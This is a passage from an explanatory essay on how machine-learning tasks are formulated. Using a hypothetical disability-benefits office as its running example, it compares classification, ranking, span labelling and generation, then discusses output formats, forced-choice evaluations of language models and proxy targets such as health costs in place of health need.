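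Classification clearly outperformed the trained version of candidate selection when the software received only the report. When it also received the exact words that named the action, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.111), and on the 12 defined codes alone it almost disappeared. Classification did better on every label except a code with just two examples. One would expect a written definition to help most with such a rare code, but two examples are too few to show that it does.

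Candidate selection could never output "Other", because "Other" has no definition to compare with a report, and a ranking always has a first item, even when nothing on the list fits. Only 3.6% of the reports were in this category, but the macro average gives all 13 labels equal weight. A system that averaged 84 on the 12 codes and scored zero on "Other" would therefore have a macro average of 77.5.

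Candidate selection can use a new code as soon as someone writes a definition for it, whereas a classifier needs new examples and retraining. The WHO classification covers more than mobility, so Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier recommend trying both approaches and revisiting the choice as the set of codes grows.

A follow-up study, *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF* (Newman-Griffis, Camacho Maldonado and colleagues, 2021), used disability claims to the US Social Security Administration. It gave "Other" a makeshift definition, "Mobility other or unspecified", so that candidate selection could return it. Classification still performed better, for mobility and also for self-care and domestic life, so the missing label does not explain the whole gap. The first study suggests that candidate selection also does worse because comparing reports with definitions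 limits the kinds of similarity a model can use. Both approaches also assume that each action has one right code, but some actions did not. For example, the report that a patient could "ambulate in the hallway and stairs" fitted two codes.

Newman-Griffis later cited the original comparison as an example of how one practical need can have several formulations. Accuracy could help choose between the two formulations in that comparison because both return a code for the same report and can be scored against the same answer key. The benefits office has no single answer key for scoring both a ranking and a set of flags.

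### Marking the evidence

A sequence labeller takes a sequence x₁, …, x_T and returns a label for every element, y₁, …, y_T. In a text, the elements are words or pieces of words, and neighbouring words with the same label form a span. In the sentence "Pt ambulated 300' in a clinic with a rolling walker", for example, the disability study's annotation scheme marks an action ("ambulated"), a measurement ("300'") and a source of assistance ("with a rolling walker").

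Sequence labelling software would highlight the relevant phrases in a file for a reviewer at the benefits office. It would not classify the claim or rank it against others, but it might help her work faster. Files for a single claim to the Social Security Administration can run to hundreds or thousands of pages. If highlighting cut a review from 60 minutes to 40, she could complete 300 reviews in the time that 200 took before. Sequence labelling is the right choice when a person will make the decision and needs to find and check the evidence.

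Sequence labelling assumes that the evidence sits in particular words. In the disability study, about 13% of the files contained no phrase about the relevant activities, even though the researchers had picked the mobility files as likely to contain some. A file without highlights could belong to someone who has no difficulties or to someone whose doctor never asked. If an applicant has nobody to help her at home and her file never mentions a carer, there is no word to highlight. A decline can also be spread across a file, as when five notes each record a slightly shorter walk but none describes a decline.

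Even when the evidence is in the text, annotators disagree about which words contain it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators at 0.778 for mobility and 0.695 for self-care and domestic life, so roughly 22% and 30% of the marked phrases had no match in another annotator's markings. The annotators also followed rules about what to leave out, including a person's usual work duties, such as a hotel employee's laundry and cleaning. That makes sense for a study of daily activities, but a reviewer deciding whether someone can hold a job might want those phrases.

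Taking a phrase out of context can even reverse its meaning. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) describes a Google result from October 2021 about what to do when someone has a seizure. Google displayed a list from a University of Utah page above the search results, but left out the words "Do not:" that came just before it. The extracted words were all on the original page, but readers saw dangerous actions presented as advice.

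### Writing an answer

A generator can return any string of text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes how a language model does this. Given the text so far, c = (w₁, …, w_t), the model assigns a probability P(w | c) to every token w in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. It draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) possible outputs of 100 tokens, while the office's classifier has only two possible outputs.

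This freedom lets a generated summary include what highlighting misses, such as the fact that the file never mentions a carer or that the applicant's walks got shorter over five visits. But the summary can also state, without any support in the file, that she lives with her daughter, and that sentence would look just like the accurate ones. The reviewer would have to open the file to find the error, and might have to read all of it to find an omission. Summaries alone also don't fit the budget. Reading 1,000 of them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and the office would still need a way to choose 200 applicants.

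Generation assumes much less than the other task types. Metzler, Tay and colleagues make this point about question-answering systems in *Rethinking Search* (2021). Early systems ranked candidate answers, and later ones selected a span from a passage. Both assume that the right answer is already among the candidates or in the passage, whereas a generative system assumes only that its vocabulary can express the answer.

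Choosing generation as the task type doesn't define what an error is. A classifier's label either matches the recorded one or doesn't, but two good summaries of the same file may have few words in common. Someone has to decide what makes a summary wrong, and whether leaving out a fact is as bad as making one up.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution and that nothing inside the model separates them, so a true answer is a coincidence unless some outside mechanism constrains the output. The first part correctly describes the format, but it also applies to classifiers, which can draw right and wrong labels from one distribution without marking the wrong ones. A true answer is not a coincidence if training makes true outputs much more probable than false ones, as it often does, notably in programming and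 mathematics. The more important difference between generation and classification is how easily someone else can check the output.

Generation works best when nobody could list the possible answers in advance but the user can easily test the one she gets. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* gives the examples of computer code, which the user can run, and the title of a half-remembered film, which she can look up. But Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, found that users with access to a text generator did not reliably test its answers before posting them.

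### Ranked results or one answer

Many people encounter the choice between ranking and generation in web search. A traditional search engine builds an index of documents, retrieves candidates for each query, scores them for relevance and shows a ranked list. In 2021, Metzler and colleagues at Google Research proposed replacing all these steps with a single model. It would learn the contents of the documents during training and write one answer to each query, with citations like those in a good Wikipedia article.

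"Rethinking Search" (Metzler et al., 2021) argues that people with a question want what an expert would tell them. A ranked list instead gives them possible answers to sort through, which the paper calls "a rather significant cognitive burden". It accepts that lists work well for shopping or for finding a particular website. It also acknowledges that the language models of the time made things up and could not cite the documents they had learned from, and presents both as problems for research to solve.

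*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) rejected the proposal on technical and conceptual grounds. The technical objection was that language models learn only the form of language, so expecting them to do arithmetic or reason about time was a "category error". This objection is much weaker now, because current models do both well. The conceptual objection, which applies however good the models are, is that people also search to learn what their options are, and a single answer doesn't show them.

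Shah and Bender imagine someone who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A generated answer might combine several of these pages and link to one or two. A list lets the searcher see that different kinds of organisation offer help and begin to compare them.

In another of Shah and Bender's examples, an American asks for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not knowing that the right number depends on her insurer or hospital. A librarian would ask about her insurance. A page of results would at least show the names of different insurers next to different numbers, so she might notice herself that the number depends on the insurer. Shah and Bender expected a language model to produce one number with no such context. A current chatbot may well solve the problem by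 asking about her insurance, but only if it detects that information is missing.

Giving a single answer can also endorse a bad question. In 2021, Google responded to "What is the ugliest language in India?" by displaying a snippet of text above its ordinary results that gave the answer as Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argue that answering such a question accepts its premise. The fault lay in presenting any text as the answer, so the example is weaker evidence against generation than it seems. A generator can explain that no language is objectively the ugliest, whereas a ranker can only put some other page first.

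Ranked lists also have weaknesses. The order of results involves value judgements, as Phillips-Brown's hurricane example showed, and a predatory company can reach the top. Present systems also let misinformation appear beside credible sources, which Shah and Bender themselves call "clearly insufficient". People don't read a results page evenly, either. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), a controlled eye-tracking study, found that people focused more than normal on the top items of result pages with direct answers. People therefore consider a narrower range of sources than the page contains.

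Shah and Bender also complained that Metzler and colleagues cited no evidence that anyone had asked for such a system. *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, their own later article, contains some evidence of demand. In a survey of more than 1,300 online workers, 61% could not imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. In a study of 89 adults, a third of those with low health literacy found a suitable clinical trial with help from a conversational agent, and none did with an ordinary search engine alone. That agent guided people's searches, so the finding is stronger support for searching through conversation than for replacing search results with one answer.

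The later article also argues that a little effort, or "friction", is useful because it gives people a chance to question what they find and revise what they are looking for. This is convincing for the person facing eviction, who doesn't yet know what to ask for, but much less so for someone who wants to know the height of Mount Fuji. The benefit of a list also depends on people making that effort, and many may just click the first result.

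Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that moving from ranking to generation changes who does the judging. Search engines left users to compare sources, while a fluent answer makes that comparison optional. They apply this even to systems that retrieve documents before writing, which in their view become "more convincing rather than more knowing". Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure whether people check less. It also undervalues links, which let readers compare the answer with its source. How much this helps depends on how often people open the links, and *Envisioning Information Access Systems* calls for user studies to find out.

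### Whether the types are interchangeable

Someone could object that this section overstates the importance of the task type, because one type converts easily into another. Sorting cases by a classifier's probabilities gives a ranking, and applying a cutoff to a ranking gives two classes. Sequence labelling classifies each word in turn. A language model can output a class label, an ordered list or a quotation, depending on the prompt.

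For the benefits office, the objection is partly right. Suppose a classifier gives three applicants probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of qualifying, and that 90% of the people given 0.9 do qualify, and likewise for the other values. Sorting the probabilities ranks the applicants, and adding them up gives an expected 1.8 who qualify. An office with such probabilities for all 1,000 applicants could use its 200 reviews on those most likely to qualify and estimate how many of the rest were likely to qualify too. It would mostly avoid having to choose between ranking and classification.

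A ranking can't be converted back into probabilities. Squaring the three probabilities gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which produce the same order but add up to 1.26 rather than 1.8. A ranker trained only to get the order right could return either set of scores, so their sum has no meaning. Turning its ranking into classes requires a cut-off, which the ranking doesn't provide. If the office uses its capacity of 200 as the cut-off, it defines "qualifies" as being among the 200 it has time for.

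Converting a classifier into a ranker can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose Carla is 95% likely to qualify but would only just meet the standard. Dev is 70% likely to qualify, and if he does, it is because he cannot wash or eat without help. Sorting by probability puts Carla first because her case is clearer, although Dev's need may be much greater. To rank by severity, the office would need records of how severe past cases were, which a history of yes-or-no decisions does not contain. That history also doesn't show which phrases in a file were evidence. The task type a team chooses at the start determines what it pays people to record, and later conversions are limited to those records.

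Language models make it easier to convert one task type into another, but someone still has to choose the type. Whoever writes a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer has chosen to use the model as a classifier, with fixed classes and no room for degrees.

In search, the important choice is the type of output that reaches the user. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* points out that a language model can rephrase a query so that it matches more documents, which leaves the searcher with a list to explore. If a system retrieves documents and then summarises them, its designers can show the list next to the summary. But if the model answers directly, as Metzler and colleagues propose, there may be no list to show, and the model generates any citations along with the answer.

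The task type also affects what the office can truthfully tell the people it turns away. If an applicant ranked 240th gets no review, a letter based on classification would tell her that she does not meet the standard, which she could contest with evidence about her own health. A letter based on ranking would tell her that 200 other people had priority, and to contest that she would need to know about their health as well. The office could produce either letter from the same scores, but in a year when 300 people qualify, the classification letter would be false because she would be one of them.

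## Choosing the output format: what answers the system is able to give

If the benefits office chooses classification, it still has to decide which answers the classifier can give. These might be just "qualifies" and "does not qualify", one of several levels of severity, a probability for each level, or a message that the file contains too little information to judge. The output format is this set of available answers. It limits later decisions because, even if the classifier never makes a mistake, anyone who sees only its output has to treat two applicants with the same output alike.

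### Cutting a five-level scale to two

Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 applicants on a five-level scale and find that 150 have no disability, 250 have a mild disability, 300 moderate, 200 severe and 100 complete. The office either pays the benefit or doesn't, so it has to choose where to divide the scale in two.

| "Disabled" means | Applicants with that label | Reported prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 850 | 85% |
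| Moderate or worse | 600 | 60% |
| Severe or worse | 300 | 30% |
| Complete | 100 | 10% |

The applicants' health is the same in every row. If the office sets the cutoff at "severe", an applicant with a moderate disability gets the same label as one with no disability, although she may be only slightly better off than someone above the cutoff. People with severe and complete disabilities also get the same label as each other.

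The cutoff affects which changes show up in the statistics. If a rehabilitation programme moved all 100 people with complete disabilities up to "severe", the reported prevalence would stay at 30%. If it moved 50 people from "severe" to "moderate", prevalence would fall to 25%. A manager who has to reduce the reported figure would therefore make more progress by helping people close to the cutoff than by helping those in the worst health.

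Moving the cut can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in a northern district 50% of applicants have a moderate disability, 15% a severe one and 5% a complete one, while the southern figures are 5%, 20% and 15%. Prevalence is 70% in the north and 40% in the south if the cut is at "moderate", but 20% in the north and 35% in the south if it is at "severe".

There are good reasons to use two categories anyway. Reviewers can apply them quickly and more consistently, since two reviewers whose grades differ by one level still choose the same label unless the cutoff falls between those grades. The applicant gets a definite answer that she can appeal. A finer scale also adds little if reviewers can't reliably tell its levels apart.

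The office can get most of these advantages by recording five levels and converting them to two for the decision. If it kept only the two labels and the law later extended the benefit to moderate disabilities, staff would have to review 700 refused files to find the 300 people who now qualify.

### Which categories exist

Severity levels are ordered, so moving a badly placed cutoff can correct the problem. But some sets of categories include none that fits certain people, wherever the boundaries are drawn. The best-documented example is automatic gender recognition, which assigns a gender to a person in a photograph or video.

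Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, analysed 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition from 1995 to 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as something that physical features reveal. The last two figures are lower partly because many papers didn't discuss the matter. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged "female" showed a man in a wig, but did not mention that the person might be transgender.

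Commercial software used the same two categories. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten image-analysis services. Eight classified gender, and none offered a third option. The researchers then tested four services on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs tagged #woman, 97.6% of those tagged #man, 87.3% of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5% of those tagged #transman. For #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, accuracy was 0%.

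That last figure follows from the output format, so Scheuerman and colleagues did not need to run the software to get it. More varied training photographs might improve the result for trans men, but they could not improve it for non-binary people, because none of the software's possible answers is right for them.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this. The average over the four groups for which a right answer exists is 88.4%, while the average over all seven is 50.5%. A developer who labels the test photographs with the same two categories will see only the first kind of figure. The problem would also be nearly invisible in a representative sample. If one person in 100 is non-binary, a two-category classifier can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about every non-binary person.

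Keyes argues that an error rate that falls disproportionately on one population is discrimination, even if that population is small, and that most other systems already treat trans people as outliers. How much harm the errors do depends on how the technology is used. Researchers have proposed it for billboards and for bathroom doors. At a bathroom door, the software would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in, so a mistake could lead to a call to the police.

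Adding a third gender category would work on a form, where people describe themselves. It would help little in a face classifier, which would then have to guess from someone's appearance whether they are non-binary. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier technical fixes, which adjust the processing but overlook the relationship between the system and the person it classifies, even though gender is a matter of self-identification.

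Developers can also choose to claim less about the people in an image. One of the services, Clarifai, called its output "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which describe only how someone looks. Google's service did not classify gender from faces, and in 2020 Google replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its separate image-labelling feature. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred gender and emotional state. However, *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that the image-labelling models it tested still treated gender as binary, and that the label "Sexy" went only to images that the gender classifier had marked as female.

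### One label, several labels or a score

A classifier with mutually exclusive categories usually divides a total probability of 1 among them. If the only categories are "male" and "female", any evidence against one counts as evidence for the other, and the higher score can never be below 0.5. Scheuerman and colleagues found a photograph of a young woman next to a statue that scored 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A program that kept only the winning label would have recorded her as female, just as if the score had been 0.99999. Three of the eight services returned a label with no score.

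The alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label, so the scores need not add up to 1. The same service labelled the same photograph "child" (0.986), "adult" (0.893), "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904). With this format, the system can answer that several labels fit, or none. It suits cases like the therapist's note that fitted two activity codes.

But several labels can be harder to use than one. Microsoft's service labelled one woman "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man", and a developer would have to decide what to do with the conflicting labels. A system that may return any number of codes can also avoid missing the right one by returning all of them, so someone has to limit the number of answers or penalise the extra ones.

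Even a single label with a score can leave out important information. Suppose the office's classifier labels both Elif and Frank "severe" with a probability of 0.6. Elif's remaining 0.4 is on "moderate", and Frank's is on "complete". If the benefit starts at "severe", Elif has a 60% chance of qualifying and Frank is certain to qualify. Only the full distribution over the five levels shows this difference.

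The main argument for showing only a label is that reviewers who see a distribution may each apply their own threshold, so Elif's result would depend on who opens her file. The office could avoid this by setting one threshold for everybody, but it would then have to defend that threshold. Scores can also mislead, because a score of 0.99 for "female" shows only that the model scores "female" far above "male", not that either word fits.

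### "None of these" and declining to answer

In emotion recognition, people and software have to choose from a list that may not contain the right answer. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for reading anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from people's faces. At the time, Microsoft sold software that returned a confidence score for each of these emotions, as well as for contempt and "neutral". But a face can show none of these emotions without being neutral. For example, someone who scowls because she is concentrating isn't angry, but her face isn't neutral either.

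Much of the research behind such products used the same kind of list. In 83 of the 87 studies in a 2002 meta-analysis of how people interpret faces, participants only matched faces to a few emotion words or stories. Studies of this kind rarely let participants answer that no word fitted. In the meta-analysis, average agreement with the expected emotion ranged from 58% to 93%, depending on the emotion and on whether the viewer and the person pictured shared a culture. In a later study, people from several countries described faces in their own words, and their answers matched the expected emotion only 25% to 49% of the time.

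The format does not explain the whole gap, because the studies used different photographs and participants. Guessing explains some of it, since a person choosing at random from six words will be right about 17% of the time. Experiments that changed the list give better evidence of the format's effect. One researcher restricted the available words and got participants to agree that frowning faces showed fear. Barrett and colleagues also describe participants choosing by elimination and picking words they had not used yet.

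Researchers kept using lists because participants understand them and the answers are easy to score. Free answers are harder to score because someone has to decide whether "grieving", "blue" and "disappointed" all count as "sad". But the lists also made it hard to discover that the categories were wrong. Any format without a "none" option has the same problem, because people have no way to record that none of the options fit. The annotators of the physical therapy notes had the label "Other", and without it they could not have recorded that some reports fitted no code.

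A "none" option alone would not have made emotion recognition reliable. In studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, people made the expected face during only about 22% of emotional episodes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors portraying 13 emotion categories and found moderately reliable and specific expressions for only three of them.

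Tracy of the University of British Columbia and others argue that facial expressions are meaningful even though they don't match six categories one to one, in a reply summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* supports this argument, finding 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences in 45,231 videos of people's reactions. A system limited to six categories may therefore overstate what some faces show and miss real differences between others.

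A more cautious system would report the movement, such as "frowning", and leave the interpretation to someone who knows the situation. European law now makes roughly this distinction. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites these systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in the research. It also says that detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, does not count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

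"None of these" is an answer about the case, whereas a system that abstains gives no answer. Designers often add abstention by setting a score below which the system doesn't answer. Suppose the office's classifier judges 95% of 800 applications correctly and 65% of the other 200, and its scores separate the two groups. If it answers all 1,000, it makes 40 + 70 = 110 mistakes. If it passes the 200 uncertain files to staff who judge them correctly, only the 40 mistakes remain, but the office uses all 200 reviews it has budgeted for.

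Abstention also makes some people wait longer for a decision. Applicants who rarely see a doctor have little in their files, so they may make up most of the uncertain cases and wait longest. A delay is probably better than a wrongful refusal, but the office should check who is waiting. Abstention works only if low scores mark the doubtful cases, which depends partly on whether training rewards the system for abstaining.

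A minimum score would have caught the photograph with the statue, but not a non-binary person whom the software classifies as female with a score of 0.99. Staff also need to know why they received a file. If evidence is missing, they can ask the applicant for more records, but if her condition fits none of the categories, more records won't help and someone should reconsider the categories.

### Forced choices in tests of language models

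A language model can answer a question in its own words, but researchers who test one often restrict its answers to a few options so that a program can score them. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, presents 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned" and offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) identified 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four answers.

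When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice, four never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only six were refusals. The test cannot record a balanced answer, so the earlier studies had pushed the models to pick a side and then reported their choices.

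In another experiment, the researchers removed the options and asked two of the models to write something like a blog post giving their opinion, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

The missing neutral option cannot explain these reversals, because both versions demanded a stance. A tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states might explain them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, cites evidence that language models have this tendency, so it collects open-text answers as well as ratings on a five-point scale. But open-text answers do not reveal a stable opinion either. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the request for a written opinion, GPT-3.5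 contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice version.

These models are now old, and later studies conflict on how forced choice affects models' answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes one study in which models' choices looked increasingly random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural effects were stronger without fixed options, and a third in which answers were fairly consistent across both formats. Researchers therefore have no standard correction for predicting what a model would write freely from its multiple-choice results.

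*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, while accepting that it misses the richness of open answers. It cites research in which models leaned the same way on various questionnaires. These results reasonably support comparing models by questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence of what models write for users, especially if the other questionnaires also have fixed options.

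Factual questions have an answer key, which makes the effect of the format easier to measure. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models 150 questions about the news, once with five options and once with none. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without. Random guessing accounts for only about three points of this 16-point gap, since models that knew 83.6% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 86.9%. The options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the models recognise an answer they could not produce.

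The options can even give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option test of truthfulness and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge where chance is 10%. This shows that a high score need not mean that a model could answer without the options, though it doesn't prove that models use such shortcuts when they can also read the question.

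Chandak and colleagues propose letting the model answer freely and having a second model check whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based check of the free answers was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The multiple-choice results agreed with that check much less, at 0.26.

The two studies had different results on whether the format changes how models rank. The order of the six models stayed much the same in the news study, while Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank significantly. Both findings could be right, since a modest effect can reorder models with similar scores but not models whose scores are far apart. Answer matching can't settle the dispute over political tests, however, because there is no reference answer to whether all authority should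 be questioned.

### When losing information is defensible

A defender of simple formats can rightly reply that every usable output leaves out information. Only the applicant's whole file keeps everything, and the office wanted software because its staff couldn't read 1,000 files. So a format isn't objectionable merely because it leaves something out.

Preserving as much information as possible is also a poor rule for choosing a cutoff. Information theory measures in bits how much a label reveals about an applicant's original level. In the severity example, the five-level scale carries about 2.23 bits per applicant. A cut at "moderate" keeps 0.97 bits, and a cut at "severe" keeps 0.88. The first cut is more informative only because it divides the applicants more evenly, which does not justify paying a benefit to 300 more people.

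A more useful test is whether people who share an output should get the same treatment in the decision at hand. Merging severe and complete disabilities is harmless if both groups receive the same payment. If the office later used the merged labels to assign hours of home care, people who cannot wash or eat without assistance would get too little help. Whether two people should be treated alike is partly a value judgement, so anyone who reuses a format for a different decision needs to justify it again.

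A forced choice is reasonable when it matches how the model will be used. If a company plans to use a language model to answer "agree" or "disagree", it should test the model that way. If the worry is that a model will influence millions of people who ask it for essays, researchers should examine the essays. Röttger and colleagues recommend matching tests to likely uses and limiting conclusions to those uses.

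Two further problems turn a loss of information into a bias. The loss may fall on the same people every time, as it does on non-binary people in a two-category gender classifier. The label may also assert more than the evidence supports. The label "angry" leaves out most of what a camera recorded, but its more serious fault is factual, because it adds a claim about someone's feelings.

People also need a way to dispute a category. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, describes an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although they fit better under fruit in biology. The ruling followed the way people use tomatoes, and those who disagreed could argue their case in court. Schlangen argues that a system cannot answer for its labels in this way, so the organisation that deploys it has to. Keyes discusses a billboard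 that would show cars to men and dresses to women. If it classified a trans man as female, he could object only if the company running it had given him a way to do so.

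## Choosing a recorded outcome as the target

The benefits office's classifier has to learn from past cases that already have answers. Many teams take those answers from records of what happened later, such as the cost of a patient's care, a death in hospital or a second call about the same child. These look like safe targets because they record events rather than opinions, and a team can measure how well a model predicts them.

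A model can accurately predict a recorded outcome that isn't what its users need to know. The outcome may be a proxy that works better for some groups than for others. Past decisions may have changed the outcome. Users may also want to know what would happen in circumstances that the records don't cover.

### Health cost in place of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically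 put forward patients for its programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs that year. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Someone who checked the software only against costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

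The two groups' health differed much more. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

The gap arose because hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $1,800 less. White patients with four conditions would then cost $8,000 a year, as would Black patients with an average of 4.9 conditions. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give both groups the same score, so more accurate cost predictions would not close the gap.

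All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to find transport or get time off work, and research has documented distrust among Black patients and discrimination by doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

To measure how much the bias affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair was equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how unequal the existing scores were, but not what better software would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year that the software was meant to predict.

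### Construct validity

Health need is a construct, and cost is a proxy for it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends treating such a substitution as a measurement, as social scientists do. A measurement model links a construct to observable data, and writing the model down makes its assumptions explicit. Using cost to compare patients' needs assumes that people with equal needs have equal costs, apart from random error.

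Construct validity, or how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure, is different from reliability, or whether repeated measurements agree. Cost is a very reliable measure, since two clerks who add up the same bills will get the same total, but that does not make it a valid measure of need.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises several components of construct validity from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The figures from the hospital show how cost does on each:

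- Content validity asks whether the measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct. Cost leaves out any illness that nobody treated.
- Convergent validity asks whether it correlates with other measures of the construct. Cost does, because sicker patients generally receive more care.
- Discriminant validity asks whether it also picks up other constructs. Cost picks up access to care as well as need.
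- Predictive validity asks whether it predicts related things that people can observe. Patients with high cost scores did tend to have more chronic conditions.
- Hypothesis validity asks whether it supports what researchers already know about the construct. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their costs were only 12% higher.

A team that checked only for correlation would have approved cost as a proxy. The team would also have had to ask what else raises or lowers costs to see why cost is a poor proxy, and that requires some knowledge of how patients get care.

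### What other targets would have changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

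| Target | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. An analyst who chose the target that was easiest to predict would not notice this difference, because it does not appear in the performance figures.

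The manufacturer had a reason to predict costs, since the programmes exist partly to save money. Other developers also predicted costs, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they did so. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a buyer who cared only about money would therefore be better served by predicting avoidable costs than total costs. This criticism doesn't depend on any view about racial equality, and a defender of the technical view of formulation could accept it as ordinary engineering advice.

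Choosing between avoidable costs and chronic conditions is harder to treat that way. Both targets are defensible, but using avoidable costs produces a group that is 21.0% Black, while using chronic conditions produces one that is 26.7% Black. Someone has to decide how much the programme is meant to save money and how much it is meant to treat illness.

Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised their share to 26.9%.

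### Outcomes that past decisions changed

A target that measures its construct well can still mislead if earlier decisions affected it. This problem is called decision dependency, and the child-welfare hotline described earlier is an example. Staff investigate some calls (T = 1) and screen out others (T = 0), and the recorded outcome Y is whether someone reports the child again within six months. Investigated families may receive services such as counselling and home visits, which can make another report less likely.

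Each child has two potential outcomes, Y(0) if staff screen out the call and Y(1) if they investigate, and the records contain only one of them. E[Y | X] is the expected outcome under past practice, but a call screener needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if staff screened out every call.

Suppose children in group A have a 40% risk of another report if staff screen them out and a 10% risk if staff investigate. Staff investigated half of them, so their recorded rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. Children in group B have a 30% risk, and staff investigated none of them, so their recorded rate is 30%. A model that learns these rates perfectly will rank group B as more urgent. If staff follow it, they will stop investigating the children whom investigation helped most.

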